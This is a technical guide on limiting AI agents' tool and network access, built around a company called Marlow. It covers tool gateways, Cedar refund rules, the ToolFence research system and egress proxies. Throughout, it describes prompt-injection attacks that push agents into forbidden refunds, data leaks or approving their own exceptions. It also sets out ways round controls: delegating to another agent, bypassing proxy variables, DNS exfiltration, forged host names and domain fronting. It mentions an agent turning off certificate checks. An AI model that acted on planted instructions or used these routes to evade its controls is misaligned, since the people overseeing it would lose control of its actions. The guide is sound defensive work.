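For lasting differences between teams, GitHub lets an enterprise mark its MCP lists as overridable. Teams can change only the settings marked this way. A team that sets its own value uses it in place of the default, and other teams keep the default. This general rule suggests that a team's list replaces the central one, although GitHub's announcement of the MCP lists says that teams can define theirs "on top of your baseline", which could mean that the central entries still apply. A team with its own deny list could therefore lose a central ban, so Marlow should leave the deny list fixed and delegate only the allow list.

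GitHub's documents also conflict on whether a team can restore bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. In an example from the announcement of team settings, one team regains the choice to use it. The current reference says that no team can restore it once any layer has disabled it. Marlow can test this with an ordinary team member before promising the team an exception.

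Developers can help maintain a list without controlling it. GitHub suggests making the repository that holds the central settings visible within the company, so that users can propose changes through pull requests. A developer can write the entry and explain why it is needed, and someone else decides whether to accept it.

Marlow could let team leads approve documentation sites that visitors cannot post to, while only the security team could approve hosts that accept uploads or tools that change production data. Only the security team should be able to lift a central deny. The coding agent should not be able to approve or merge a change to the lists, because a planted instruction could lead it to approve its own exception.

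## Filtering tools at a gateway

Marlow runs its customer-service agent behind a tool gateway, mainly to limit refunds. The gateway applies Marlow's list of tools when the agent requests its tools and again when the agent calls one.

### One refund, from the customer's message to the log

A customer writes that Marlow has charged them twice. To get the agent's tools, the agent application connects to the gateway and presents a token, a short signed document that states who is connecting and in what role. The gateway verifies the signature and takes the role from the token, so a customer can't change it by claiming to be Marlow's finance director. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* describes a stricter arrangement in which each agent must also present its own certificate.

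The application then requests the list of tools. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, describes a simple way to filter it. Each tool in the gateway's registry has one or more tags, such as `payments` or `developer`, and a policy file lists the tags each role may use. The gateway returns only the tools with a matching tag. At Marlow, the customer-service agent would receive the payments and chat tools, and the description of `delete_repository` would never reach its model.

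The model reads the complaint, looks up the charges and chooses `issue_refund`. The gateway checks whether the role may use this tool and whether the arguments satisfy the rules. If the call passes, the gateway forwards it to the MCP server for payments. In AWS's design, the gateway uses its own credential to log in to each tool server, so the agent doesn't need a key to the payments service.

The gateway also logs its decision and, if it refuses the call, returns an explanation. In AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, a refusal looks like an ordinary tool result marked as an error, with a message that policy does not allow the call. The model can then tell the customer that a staff member will have to issue the refund.

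### Why one check is not enough

If the gateway only filtered the list, the agent could still call a hidden tool by name. The model might make up a plausible name or copy one from a planted instruction. The application might also have a list it saved before Marlow withdrew a tool. Checking each call covers all of these cases.

The check on the call would be enough to stop a forbidden tool from running, but without a filtered list the model would keep trying to use it. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, a tutorial, shows this with an MCP server for public statistics. The server has one tool that searches for available data and another that retrieves the figures. The example policy permits only the search, but the gateway passes on the full list of tools. When a user asks how diabetes levels in Peru compare with those in Slovakia, the agent searches, tries to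 retrieve the figures and is refused. The log contains two refused calls, and the agent's answer is incomplete.

The same log could mislead an auditor. A line between the two refusals shows the name of the refused tool and the word "ALLOWED", but no status code. Google explains that the gateway writes this line when it closes the connection after a refusal. An auditor should therefore check the status codes as well as the decisions.

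Filtering the list also keeps the descriptions of unapproved tools out of the model's input. A server's developer writes these descriptions, so a malicious developer can plant instructions in them that reach the model before the agent calls any tool.

The gateway filters the list before the agent has supplied any arguments, so this filter has to be less precise than the check on the call. AWS lists a tool if the rules would permit at least one possible call to it. Marlow's agent would see `issue_refund` even though the gateway would refuse a refund of $10,000. Agentgateway, an open-source gateway, also removes from the list any tools that its rules do not allow.

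Besides tools, an MCP server can offer prompts, which are ready-made message templates, and resources, such as files. AWS's gateway always lets both through, regardless of the policy, so a server could still deliver text to Marlow's agent after Marlow had denied all of that server's tools.

Google's gateway can refuse prompts and resources, but the rule in the tutorial permits any request that doesn't name a tool, so that the client can set up the connection and request the list of tools. This exception may also let prompts and resources through, so Marlow should test the rule before copying it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS*, the July version of MCP removed the initial handshake, so a gateway for that version needs fewer such exceptions.

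### Uppala's comparison of prompts and a gateway

Uppala tested whether a list in the prompt could replace a gateway. The test used 507 tools based on real services, such as GitHub and the payments company Stripe. Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the most suitable tool lay outside the agent's role, such as asking an analytics agent for a refund. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation, fifty only implied it, fifty claimed a senior rank ("I'm the CFO"), and fifty began with a harmless request that prepared the way for a forbidden one.

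Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model saw between 71 and 182 tools, some permitted and some forbidden, without any guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools and a prompt that listed every permitted tool and prohibited the rest. In the third, a gateway removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

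| Model | No guidance | List in the prompt | Behind the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The list in the prompt helped every model, but to very different degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 was especially susceptible to claims of rank, choosing the forbidden tool in 96 per cent of those tasks without guidance and in 22 per cent with the list. The list did not help Qwen when a task only implied the forbidden operation; it chose the forbidden tool in 52 per cent of those tasks without the list and in 58 per cent with it. A long list also adds text to every request. Uppala estimates that naming 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

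The gateway took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to produce a filtered list, and 99 per cent of 1,000 requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. Uppala measured this on a single machine under controlled conditions, so a busy gateway on a company network would probably take longer. The figures do not include the check on each tool call.

#### How far to trust the figures

The experiment probably overstates how often a prompt would fail in practice. Uppala's settings forced the model to choose a tool for every task, so it could not decline or ask a question. In a second test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil. With the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99 per cent of these requests, compared with 35 per cent for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama. The requests differed from those in the main experiment, but the result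 suggests that forced choice accounts for much of Haiku's failure rate and less of Qwen's and Llama's.

Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are small models from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small one from 2025. Larger and newer models may follow a list more reliably. Uppala reports no dependable relationship between a model's general ability and its compliance, but three models are too few to be sure.

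The last column contains zeros because the gateway had removed every forbidden tool from the list, so the models had none to choose. Uppala therefore calls the result zero "by construction". The result does not show whether an attacker could get past the gateway with a forged token, or what would happen if somebody gave a tool the wrong tag. The comparison still favours the gateway, because Marlow would have to test whether each new model obeys a prompt, while the filter works the same way for all of them.

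Filtering had mixed effects on ordinary work. Uppala gave each model 140 tasks that it could complete with permitted tools. Llama's success rate rose from 73.6 per cent with all the tools visible to 82.1 per cent behind the gateway. Haiku's was low in both cases, at 16.4 and 18.6 per cent. Qwen's fell from 59.3 to 48.6 per cent, or fifteen tasks. The gateway did not refuse any permitted call, so Uppala attributes the differences to the change in the tools each model could see. Marlow should retest its routine tasks after filtering the list, even if the log shows no refusals.

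### A refund rule in Amazon's gateway

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore uses rules that administrators write in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the rules are kept outside the tools, as well as outside the agent, because checks scattered through the code of many tools are hard to audit.

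A Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the rules combine: default deny applies, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. Marlow's rule for refunds could look like this, with the gateway's name shortened:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"marlow-gateway"
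)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refunds" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

To evaluate a call, the gateway fills in the rule's four parts from different sources. The principal is whoever the token identifies, and the token's other fields, such as the role, become tags. The action is the name of the tool, and the resource is the gateway itself. The context contains the arguments the model wrote, including the amount.

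| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $450, role `refunds` | Permit | Every condition is true |
| Refund of $750, role `refunds` | Refuse | The amount is too high, and no other rule permits the call |
| Refund of $450, role `research` | Refuse | The token has the wrong role |
| Refund of exactly $500, role `refunds` | Refuse | The rule requires less than 500 |
| Refund of $450 on another customer's charge, role `refunds` | Permit | The rule does not check whose charge it is |

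The rule above uses `<`, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. To allow that amount, Marlow has to write `<=`. This is easy to get wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but its example rule also uses `<`. Marlow should also check which unit the payments tool uses. If the tool takes amounts in cents, the rule limits refunds to less than five dollars.

The last case in the table is more serious because the model supplies the charge number as well as the amount, so a misled agent could refund a stranger's charge. The rule can rely on the role because the model cannot alter the token, but the arguments may come from an attacker.

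#### Checking the rules for mistakes

AWS chose Cedar partly because software can analyse its rules mathematically. The analysis can find a rule that never permits anything, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers. It can also find a rule that permits everything, or a prohibition that cancels a permission. If AWS detects such an error when an administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem.

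The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and someone narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The rule now permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition units, which it previously refused, so the analysis reports the new version as more permissive even though the added condition looks stricter.

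None of this establishes whether a rule matches what Marlow intended. A rule that uses `<` where Marlow meant `<=` is still logically sound. AWS can also use a language model to translate a rule from plain English into Cedar and then analyse the result, but somebody at Marlow still has to read the rule and try a few calls near its limits.

#### Many small refunds

An agent that may not issue a single $5,000 refund could still issue eleven refunds of $490. The rule above would permit all eleven because Cedar evaluates each call separately.

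AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on earlier calls. They can require an approval before an action, limit the number of calls within a period, or keep a running total below a threshold. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, administrators write them in Dogwood, a newer language that accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds conditions on a session's history.

The application that calls the gateway must supply the session's identifier with every request. If the gateway has a rule that depends on the session's history, it rejects requests without an identifier. Marlow should generate the identifier in code that the model cannot influence, since an agent that could start a new session at will might also be able to reset the session's running total.

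Agents often make several calls at once, and a rule that works for calls in sequence can fail when they overlap (InfoQ, 2026). For example, the gateway might approve two refunds before either appears in the running total. Rules that depend on past calls can also take longer to evaluate as the log grows, and Cedar's mathematical analysis does not support them. Marlow could catch excessive refunds early with such a rule and set a firm daily limit in the payments service.

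### Google's gateway and the properties of a tool

Google's Agent Gateway can allow or block tools based on their properties as well as their names. It covers outbound traffic from agents on two Google platforms, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* says the gateway by default blocks MCP servers and tools that are not in the registry, but an administrator can allow them.

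When an agent calls a tool, the gateway reads the tool's name from the request and looks it up in the registry. The registry entry records whether the tool only reads data, whether it can cause irreversible changes, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool reaches the public internet. The gateway passes this information and the agent's identity to Google's access service, which checks them against the policy.

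Marlow could therefore let its research agent use every read-only tool and forbid every destructive one, without listing the tools by name. The same two rules would immediately cover any new server the company registered. In Google Cloud's current policies, a deny rule overrides an allow rule, so the ban on destructive tools would hold even if someone later wrote an allow rule that was too broad.

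#### Who vouches for the properties

These two rules work only if the properties are accurate. In Google's tutorial, a script connects to the MCP server and saves its list of tools to a file, which the administrator uploads to the registry. The claim that a tool is read-only therefore comes from the server's developer, and nothing in the procedure tests it. Google's current policies reflect this uncertainty by calling the properties hints, as in `read_only_hint` and `destructive_hint`.

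A developer could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, either maliciously or by mistake. A developer could also interpret "read-only" differently from Marlow. For example, a tool that fetches any web address changes nothing on the site it visits, but the address can still carry private data.

Marlow should treat the generated file as a draft. A reviewer can compare each property with the tool's code or documentation, try the tool on test data and correct the file before uploading it. Each property then reflects Marlow's own judgement, at least until the server's developer changes the tool. If nobody has reviewed a server's tools like this, permitting them by name is safer.

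#### What Google's rules can inspect

The attributes Google lists for its access policies include the names of servers, tools, prompts and resources, but not the arguments of a call, so the policies could not express Marlow's limit on refunds. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* explains how to add two kinds of custom checking service. One authorises requests and receives only the headers. The other inspects content and also receives the body, which Marlow would need to read the refund amount.

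Administrators should also check the `failOpen` setting in Google's examples. Most samples set it to true with a one-second time limit, so the gateway would let a call through if the checking service failed to answer. The tutorial changes it to false when it moves from a dry run to enforcement.

### Permission by server, by tool and by argument

Microsoft's control for agents in its office software is coarser than Amazon's or Google's. On the Tools page of the Microsoft 365 admin centre, an administrator can block or unblock MCP servers for agents across the organisation. Each entry represents a whole service, such as Outlook Mail or SharePoint. This is useful for withdrawing a server quickly, but blocking the mail server to stop agents from sending messages would also stop them from reading mail through it. Microsoft documents the control as part of Agent 365, its service for managing agents,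 and as of April 2026 offered it only to customers with early access.

A rule for each tool would separate reading from sending, but it would not control where a message goes. Suppose Marlow lets its customer-service agent use `post_message` to pass hard cases to staff. A planted instruction could make the agent post a customer's records in a channel that Marlow shares with an outside contractor. The rule would allow the post because the tool is permitted, even though the channel is wrong.

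*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes within-tool hijacking. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, but text from another source supplies a different account. A list of permitted tools cannot distinguish the two payments because both use the same tool.

#### How ToolFence works

ToolFence is a research system that creates narrow permissions for each task. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate language model receives the user's request and a set of reviewed tool descriptions. The model writes a permission for each step it expects the task to need. Each permission specifies the tool and its effect, limits how many times the agent may use the tool, and specifies where each sensitive argument must come from. For example, one argument might have to match the user's request exactly, while another might have to appear in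 a particular tool's output.

A conventional program then checks every call against these permissions. If the user has asked for one payment of $100 to BillPay, the program permits that payment once. It refuses a second payment or a $100 payment to Mallory, the attacker in the example.

The initial plan may leave out a legitimate step. When a call has no matching permission, another language model, isolated from the agent, can review the call and grant permission. This makes the system more useful but gives an attacker a target, because the reviewing model can grant permissions it should refuse.

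#### What the measurements show

AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. On these tasks, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks against the model Qwen3-max from 21.2 per cent to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.3 per cent of its tasks with ToolFence and 66.3 per cent with no defence. In a sample of 200 cases, the agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without it. Two rival systems also reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks with them.

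Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence with parts removed one at a time, using a different benchmark and the model Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks succeeded in 45.4 per cent of cases without a defence, 5.1 per cent with all of ToolFence, and 24.0 per cent with only the argument checks removed. The remaining rules, which cover tools, stages and numbers of uses, therefore stopped many attacks, but the argument checks stopped many that those rules missed.

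Another test measured how many unauthorised calls would pass under increasingly detailed permissions. Each row of the table adds one condition to the row above it.

| What the permission specifies | Unauthorised calls accepted, AgentDojo banking | Unauthorised calls accepted, Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name only | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Also the source of sensitive arguments | 84.5% | 79.6% |
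| Also the stage of the task | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| Also the number of uses | 6.0% | 0% |

The system accepted every legitimate call at all four levels. Li and colleagues included repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage in the test set, and a rule about names cannot detect either kind, so the 89 per cent in the first row does not mean that nine out of ten real attacks would get past a list of tool names. Together, the conditions on stage and number of uses caught 226 of the 285 unauthorised calls.

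One rival defence, which restricts tools by name, did much better against the attacks planted in AgentDojo. It has a model choose the relevant tools for each task and hides the rest. It reduced successful attacks on Qwen3-max to 1.5 per cent, because most of AgentDojo's attacks need a tool that the task does not. It was weaker against attacks that reused the task's own tools, and the agent completed only 48.3 per cent of its ordinary tasks. A central list that covers everything an agent might ever need would hide fewer tools than this filter, so it would probably stop fewer attacks.

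ToolFence was least effective against attacks that spread their instructions over many records and led the agent through several legitimate steps first. Between 20.1 and 38.3 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. ToolFence also failed when the attacker's account number appeared in the user's request, since the number then came from an approved source. The researchers used attacks prepared in advance, and an attacker who knew how ToolFence worked might do better.

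#### Argument rules that Marlow can write centrally

A central list cannot contain the details of every customer's request, so Marlow could not reproduce ToolFence in its gateway. The list can still restrict arguments with only a few correct values. For example, a rule could let `post_message` post only to the staff support channel. For refunds, Marlow could set a maximum amount and require the charge being refunded to come from an earlier step.

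In AWS's example of such a requirement, a rule permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned earlier in the same session, so the model cannot make up an account number. Marlow could likewise require that `issue_refund` use a charge the agent has already looked up. This alone would not protect other customers, because a misled agent could look up another customer's charge first. The lookup tool would also have to return only the signed-in customer's charges, and the customer's identity should come from the login, not from the model.

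### What a gateway misses

A gateway relies on its registry being correct. If somebody tagged a payments tool as `analytics`, the gateway would offer it to every analytics agent. An attacker who stole the key that signs the agents' tokens could create a token for any role. Uppala excludes both attacks on the registry and theft of the key from the claims for the filtering design. Marlow should limit who can edit the registry as carefully as it limits who can edit the rules, and should keep the signing key out of reach of every agent.

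A registry can also pass on a malicious description from an approved server. ToolFence therefore keeps two records of each tool. The agent sees a catalogue entry that may contain the developer's own text, but the component that grants permissions uses only a reviewed record. A malicious description may still mislead the agent, but it cannot widen the agent's permissions. Marlow could follow the same principle by never deriving a tag or a rule directly from text that a server supplies.

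An agent can get around a gateway's restrictions by delegating to another agent, even when every rule is correct. Suppose the coding agent can send requests to the customer-service agent. The gateway would refuse a refund from the coding agent, but a planted bug report could lead the coding agent to ask the customer-service agent to issue one. The gateway would permit that call because the customer-service agent has the right role. Uppala's design does not protect against this.

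The simplest remedy is to treat one agent's access to another like any other permission. Google's registry can list agents as destinations, so an administrator can write rules for which agents may contact each other. When Marlow's agents need to cooperate, each request should include the identity of the agent that started the task, and the gateway should permit only what both agents may do. This works only if every agent in the chain passes on that identity in a form the next one cannot alter.

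A gateway's rules apply only to traffic routed through it, so direct connections and shell commands bypass them. Google lets an administrator restrict agents on its platforms to approved gateways, but this restriction does not cover a coding agent on a developer's laptop.

Marlow can make a direct connection less useful by storing the payments credential only in the gateway. An agent that contacted the payments service directly would then have no credential to log in with. The agent could still send data to a host that requires no login, or to one for which an attacker has supplied a credential. To block those connections, Marlow has to filter network traffic.

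## Filtering outbound network traffic through a proxy

A shell command that Marlow's coding agent runs can open a connection without going through the tool gateway. An outbound proxy can check that connection if the command has no other route out. GitHub built one such proxy, the Agentic Workflow Firewall, for coding agents that run as automated jobs, and publishes its source code. Unlike the Copilot cloud agent's firewall, it also filters traffic from local MCP servers.

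### One HTTPS request through GitHub's firewall

Suppose Marlow runs its coding agent behind this firewall. The allow list contains `codehost.example`, which here includes all subdomains. The deny list contains `pages.codehost.example`, where the code host's customers publish pages. The agent runs a command that requests `https://api.codehost.example/v2/issues/212`. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the firewall handles the request as follows:

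1. The command tries to connect to the code host on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS. Rules in the operating system's kernel redirect the connection to Squid, an open-source proxy in a separate container. The command needs no special settings for this.
2. Squid reads the host name. HTTPS encrypts traffic with a protocol called TLS, but the first message of a TLS connection normally contains the host name unencrypted, because one machine may serve many sites and has to choose the right certificate. This field is the Server Name Indication (SNI).
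3. Squid checks the deny list. It would refuse `pages.codehost.example` at this step, although the allow list covers it.
4. Squid checks the allow list and finds a match for `api.codehost.example`. It connects to the code host and relays the encrypted data in both directions without decrypting it.
5. If the host were on neither list, Squid would refuse the connection with error code 403.

A second set of rules, on the machine that runs both containers, lets Squid connect to any host, lets the other containers contact only Squid and approved DNS servers, and drops all other traffic. If the agent starts another container, the firewall attaches it to the same network, so these rules apply to it too. Before the agent starts, the firewall also removes the agent container's permission to change network rules.

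The firewall does not restrict which files the agent can read, so a misled agent could still send their contents to a permitted host. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how Agentic Workflows reduce what such an agent could leak by keeping the key for the model provider and the credentials for MCP servers outside its container. A separate proxy holds the key, and a gateway holds the credentials.

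Refused connections appear in two logs. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* explains that Squid logs web traffic, while the kernel logs traffic that uses other protocols. An auditor who reads only Squid's log would miss a refused SSH connection, for example.

### Why the agent must have no other route out

Many programs read environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` and send their traffic to the address given there. Setting these variables is the easiest way to introduce a proxy, but programs can ignore them. The blogger simedw demonstrates this in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* with a short Python script that connects directly to another host. An agent that can write and run code can do the same. An agent behind GitHub's firewall cannot bypass the proxy by changing the variables, because the kernel redirects its connections anyway.

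AWS has a proxy for its cloud networks and tells customers to configure it through the same variables. To force traffic through the proxy, a customer also has to block direct connections.

An agent with no direct internet connection may still be able to reach other services without going through the proxy. In simedw's account, the first attempt at isolation put the agent's container on a Docker network with no direct connection to the internet. The agent could still use Docker's DNS service, reach other ports on the proxy's container, and possibly contact services on the host machine. The final version permits new connections only to the proxy's address and port. It keeps the proxy environment variables so that ordinary programs can find the proxy without further configuration.

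INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes a similar set-up on a developer's computer. The agent works in a virtual machine, and the Squid proxy runs outside it with an allow list of twelve entries. The developer added rules to block direct connections, then tested them by unsetting the proxy variables and trying to reach the internet. Any review should include this test, because while the variables are set, ordinary programs use the proxy even if a direct route exists.

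OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for isolating agents, avoids some of this work. In its Docker version, the agent's container has no network connection, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. The container sends each connection request through a private local channel to a supervising program, which applies the policy.

### Reading the host name or decrypting the traffic

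A proxy that reads only the host name can only allow or block a code host as a whole. To allow some requests to that host and block others, it has to decrypt them. To do this, it presents the program with a certificate it has signed for that host, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real host. The program accepts this certificate only if it trusts the proxy's certificate authority, which is the key and certificate that the proxy signs with.

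| | Host name only | Decrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule for the code host | Permit `api.codehost.example` | Permit GET requests under `/v2/issues/` at that host |
| Credentials in a request | The proxy cannot check them | The proxy can check, add or replace them |
| What the proxy can log | Host and port | Full address and headers |
| Certificates | No change | Every program must accept the proxy's certificate authority |
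| Programs that accept only particular certificates | Work normally | Fail without an exemption |
| Who can read the content | The program and the host | The program, the host and the proxy |

GitHub's firewall filters by host name by default because decryption requires changes to the agent's environment and breaks programs that accept only particular certificates (certificate pinning). An administrator can turn on decryption when a rule has to cover URL paths. The firewall then creates a new certificate authority for each session. The authority's certificate is valid for at most one day, and only the agent's container accepts it, which limits the damage if someone steals the key. Docker's proxy and OpenShell decrypt by default.

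An administrator can easily write a rule that the proxy cannot apply. In AWS's proxy, rules about HTTP fields do not match HTTPS requests unless decryption is on, according to AWS's *How does Network Firewall Proxy work?*. With decryption off, a deny rule for a dangerous path would have no effect on most traffic, even if the administrator had written the path correctly.

Certificates cause most of the practical trouble. Programming languages and tools look for trusted certificates in different places, and simedw has to set five environment variables to cover the common languages and tools. If one is missing, a program reports a TLS error, and the agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. That might not get the agent past the proxy, but the change could end up in the software it is writing. For programs with pinned certificates, Docker lets an administrator exempt a host from decryption.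 The proxy still checks the host and port, but it can no longer inspect requests to that host or add credentials to them.

Decryption can also cost more. In AWS Network Firewall it raises the fixed fees about 2.7 times, according to Classmethod (2026).

Marlow's proxy needs to decrypt traffic to the code host, because otherwise it cannot reject a stranger's credential. Marlow could also adopt simedw's method, in which the agent has only a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real key into each permitted request. For a documentation site that accepts no uploads, checking the host name is probably enough.

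### Forged and encrypted host names

The program that opens a connection writes the host name in the first TLS message, and it can write a false one. AWS Network Firewall relies on this name without checking that it belongs to the destination IP address. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* warns that manipulated names could therefore bypass the firewall's filter. A proxy avoids this problem if it looks up the name and opens the connection itself, because the connection then goes to whichever host the program named. AWS says its newer proxy guards against forged names, but Classmethod reported that the proxy was not yet generally available on 11 June 2026.

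In domain fronting, the name in the TLS message is genuine, but the encrypted request is for a different site at the same provider. Docker warns that this may get past its filter. A proxy needs to decrypt the request to compare the two names. OpenShell requires the names to match in the HTTPS traffic it decrypts.

Encrypted Client Hello, an extension of TLS, encrypts the real host name and leaves only a general name unencrypted, usually the hosting provider's. A proxy that relies on SNI would then check the provider's name against the list and, under default deny, refuse a permitted site. If an administrator responded by allowing the provider's name, the agent could reach every site that shares it, including any on the deny list.

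Programs configured to use a proxy still include the host name in their request to the proxy, so the extension that encrypts host names matters most for redirected connections. The encryption key usually comes from DNS. An organisation that controls its DNS resolver can withhold the records containing the key, and programs will then normally send the host name unencrypted.

### Limiting paths and methods

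An HTTP request has a method, which states what kind of operation it is. GET, HEAD and OPTIONS are meant for reading, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually create, change or remove something. In OpenShell, Marlow could write this policy for the code host:

```
network_policies:
  code_host:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.codehost.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
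        access: read-write
        deny_rules:
          - method: POST
            path: "/v2/changes/*/approval"
    binaries:
      - path: /opt/marlow/issue-server
```

The `read-write` preset permits the three reading methods plus POST, PUT and PATCH, but not DELETE, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. Deny rules override the preset. The last line limits the policy to one program, here the local MCP server for the code host.

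| Request from the MCP server | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /v2/issues/212` | Permit | The preset includes GET |
| `POST /v2/changes` | Permit | The preset includes POST, so the agent can propose a change |
| `POST /v2/changes/41/approval` | Refuse | The deny rule stops the agent from approving a change |
| `DELETE /v2/repositories/ledger` | Refuse | The preset does not include DELETE |
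| `GET /v2/issues?search=` followed by a customer's name | Permit | The policy places no condition on the search text |

Unlike a list of hosts, this rule makes the proxy block the DELETE request even when the agent's credential permits deletion. Two lines in the policy are easy to forget. Without `protocol`, OpenShell permits every method and path at the host. Without `enforcement: enforce`, it logs violations of the request rules but still forwards the requests.

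For the documentation site, Marlow could permit only the reading methods, an option Codex's cloud environments offer. The agent could then download a page but not submit a form by POST. This makes uploading a large file harder, but a reading request can still leak data in its address, as the last row of the table shows, or in its headers. The host can record both even if it returns an error. OpenShell can restrict the values of individual parameters in an address, which helps where only a few values are legitimate, such as version numbers, but does little for free-text searches.

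HTTP methods also don't reliably show what a request does. A poorly designed service can delete something in response to GET. Git uses POST when it downloads code over HTTPS, so allowing only methods meant for reading can stop the agent from cloning a repository. NVIDIA's examples include a separate rule for this kind of request.

Services that use GraphQL, a query language for APIs, often receive reads and writes as POST requests to the same address that differ only in the body. A rule based on the HTTP method would block both or permit both. OpenShell has a separate mode that reads the body to distinguish queries, which read data, from mutations, which change it.

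### DNS as a way out and a source of error

Before a program can connect to a host, something has to look up the host's IP address in the domain name system (DNS). Web filtering alone does not cover these lookups.

#### Data in the lookup itself

An agent can send data out through a DNS lookup by including it in the name being looked up, because the query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. GitHub's firewall permits lookups only through approved resolvers (the servers that answer DNS queries), which stops the agent from querying an unapproved server directly. However, an ordinary resolver forwards queries about an unfamiliar domain to that domain's own servers, so restricting the choice of resolver does not fully prevent data from leaving this way.

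The agent that simedw describes has no access to DNS. It sends the host name to the proxy, which checks the name and looks it up. AWS's proxy can also apply rules before it makes a DNS query, so a refused name never leaves the network. If an agent's programs need direct access to DNS, the resolver should answer only for names on the allow list.

A product labeled a "sandbox" may still let data leave through DNS. BeyondTrust (2026) disclosed in March that a sandbox mode in AWS's AgentCore did this. AWS first chose to change the documentation, then fixed the problem in April.

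Filtering DNS alone is not enough either. The sample system for coding agents in AWS's *Network architecture* uses a DNS firewall to resolve only permitted names. But it permits outbound HTTPS to any address, so an agent that already has an IP address can connect without a lookup. AWS accepts this gap for a "confused agent" that uses ordinary host names, but not for a sophisticated attacker. The DNS firewall costs less than a dollar a month in AWS's estimate, while the network firewall that would close the gap costs about $274 a month for each endpoint.

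#### Names that lead to private addresses

The owner of a public domain can make it resolve to a private address inside Marlow's network or to a cloud machine's metadata service. A proxy that checked only the name could then connect the agent to an internal system. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's proxy also checks the address the name resolves to. The proxy blocks private and local addresses by default, even if the host name is on the allow list, and it blocks a host whose lookup fails or times out. A wildcard entry does not count as permission for a local destination.

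OpenShell makes an exception for exact host names in the policy, which may resolve to an organisation's private addresses but never to the machine itself or to the address range that metadata services use. This is convenient for internal services. In the version documented in March 2026, Docker's proxy skipped the address check for explicitly permitted hosts, for speed. An administrator who relied on Docker's list of blocked addresses would therefore have needed to check which addresses each permitted name resolved to.

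#### Answers that change after the check

DNS answers can change between lookups. If a proxy looks up a name, approves the address and then looks the name up again to connect, the second answer may be a private address, a problem known as DNS rebinding. OpenAI says that Codex's check reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because full protection would require connecting to the exact address that passed the check. The proxy that simedw describes does connect to the address it checked. OpenAI recommends additional controls at a lower level of the network for organisations that expect hostile DNS.

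An attacker needs control over the DNS answers for a permitted name to exploit the remaining gap in Codex, which is unlikely with a short list of established hosts. The risk is much greater for an agent that may contact any public host, such as Marlow's research agent. A firewall rule that blocks Marlow's internal addresses would protect them whatever answer DNS returned.

### IPv6 and protocols other than HTTP

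The internet uses two kinds of IP address, IPv4 and IPv6. Many firewalls have separate rules for each, so a complete set of IPv4 rules can still let all IPv6 traffic through. To prevent this, simedw and GitHub turn IPv6 off in the agent's environment. Marlow could instead write equivalent rules for both, but would then have to test both sets whenever it changed either.

A web proxy also cannot interpret every protocol. GitHub's firewall redirects ordinary web traffic to the Squid proxy and drops the rest, including SSH. Docker blocks direct TCP and UDP connections, which other protocols use. Blocking this traffic is safe and simple, but an agent that downloads code through SSH has to switch to HTTPS, and one that needs a database has to reach it some other way. Browsers may try a newer version of HTTP that runs over UDP, but if a firewall drops that traffic, they normally return to the older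 version, which the proxy can check.

Codex's proxy is more permissive. Once an administrator turns it on, its default settings support SOCKS5, a proxy protocol that can carry other kinds of traffic, including UDP. OpenShell lets an administrator permit a plain TCP connection to a named host, such as a database. The policy then limits which program can connect and to where, but not the commands the program sends, so the database account should restrict what the agent can change.

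### Where to run the proxy

The four systems below run the filter in different places, which determines whose traffic it covers and how one central list reaches it.

| Placement | Traffic it covers | How widely one list applies | What needs attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine: Codex | Commands and the programs they start | One user's configuration, or managed machines | The proxy is off by default |
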